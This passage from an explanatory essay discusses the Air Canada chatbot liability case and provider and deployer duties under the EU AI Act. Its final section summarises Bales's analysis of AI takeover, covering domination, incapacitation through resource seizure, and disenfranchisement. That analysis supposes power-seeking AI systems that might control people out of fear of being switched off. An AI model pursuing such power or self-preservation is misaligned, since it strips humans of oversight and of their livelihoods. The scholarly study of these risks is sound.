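and Moffatt claimed $880.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, heard the case, and the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024) reproduces the decision. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it mostly allowed the claim.

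The decision doesn't depend on the transmission argument, though it may seem to support it. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. None of this required the tribunal to find out who determined what the chatbot wrote. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal didn't need any, because it would have decided the same way about an ordinary web page.

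The question of power therefore stays open. The reply evidently affected what Moffatt did, since the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare without it. But nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada wanted to promise refunds it didn't give, so by Abizadeh's welcome test the airline was not exercising power over Moffatt through that reply, even though it was liable.

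### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* gives the Act's definitions, which require each to be a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body. A rota program can't be either unless some other law makes it a legal person.

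Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the duties for high-risk systems as they stood after an amendment in July 2026. Among other things, a provider must have the system assessed before selling it, and must correct it if it doesn't comply. A deployer must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

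These provisions are law, but most of their practical effect is still to come. The amendment moved the deadline for high-risk systems in areas such as employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The European Commission had wanted the date to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

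The duties only roughly follow control. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market legally becomes the provider. The original provider loses that status for that system, though it must still cooperate. A contract between the two can allocate the duties differently. If the warehouse's employer replaced the vendor's logo with her own, she could take on the provider's legal duties without gaining any ability to retrain the model.

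Control matters more in the Act's new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers providers whose systems are intended to produce such material, or foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and lack adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material. The regulation sets a higher standard for "providers retaining effective control", for instance through a website, who may have to track how people misuse the system.

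Here legislators treat the power to step in as a reason for a duty, but they assign the duties to people and organisations without asking whether the system itself has any power. The ban also leaves a gap. If a system with good safeguards produces a forbidden picture by accident, perhaps neither the provider nor the deployer has broken the ban, though the person in the picture may suffer as much as if someone had made it on purpose.

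### Whether people lose what AI systems gain

All these duties depend on people being able to carry them out. Some researchers fear that AI systems could take so much power that people could no longer do so. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs.

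One party can gain power without another losing it. Bales shows that the argument to the contrary confuses two meanings of power. The power that AI systems have reason to seek, on Carlsmith's definition, is power *to* achieve things, and one party can gain that without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich while her patients recover. Power *over* someone does involve another party, but it need not disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their good.

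He distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power:

- *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power. Bales concentrates on cases in which AI systems actually use such power, since he thinks it fairly clear that very powerful systems would at least have it.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form friendships.
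- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

To dominate people, an AI system would need a reason to control them, such as wanting their labour or fearing that they would switch it off. It would therefore have to be in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to control people but not so strong that it has no use for their work and no reason to fear their anger. This zone may not exist. Force would probably also have to serve the system's goals better than trade. Countries often buy each other's goods instead of invading, because war is risky even for the winner, and an AI system that attacked people might have to fight them and whatever AI systems they still controlled. If it hired people instead, whether it dominated them would depend on what makes power over people legitimate. On one view, the power is legitimate if the workers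 benefit. Bales prefers the view that the power must be used *for* their benefit, so even a generous AI employer would dominate its workers if it cared only about its own goals.

An AI system could incapacitate people without controlling anybody, by taking the resources they need. It would have little reason to take so much unless it had what Bales calls a broadly scoped goal, one that extends over long periods and large scales, such as "make as much money as possible, for ever" rather than "advise on this trade within the next minute". A system whose goal is to have 60 people at work on Friday has no use for all the world's farmland. However, many systems outside human control, each taking a little, might together deprive people of what they need.

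Disenfranchisement, too, is much more likely if AI systems have broad goals, since a system with a modest goal rarely needs to run a civilisation to achieve it. Bales concluded in 2024 that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong, assuming AI systems will be far more capable than people and will pursue such goals without limit. But he found the arguments for those assumptions speculative and considered the matter unsettled.

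In Bales's oddest case, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems fill the rest of the galaxy with a civilisation of their own. The systems might leave the Earth alone because they care about people a little, or because people have weapons that make taking it too risky. Everyone on Earth could live well, but humanity would have almost no say in what that civilisation did. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate that question from whether the outcome would be bad. Someone judging the civilisation as a whole could reasonably say that humanity had lost nearly all its power, even if a person planning a life on Earth might not notice any loss.
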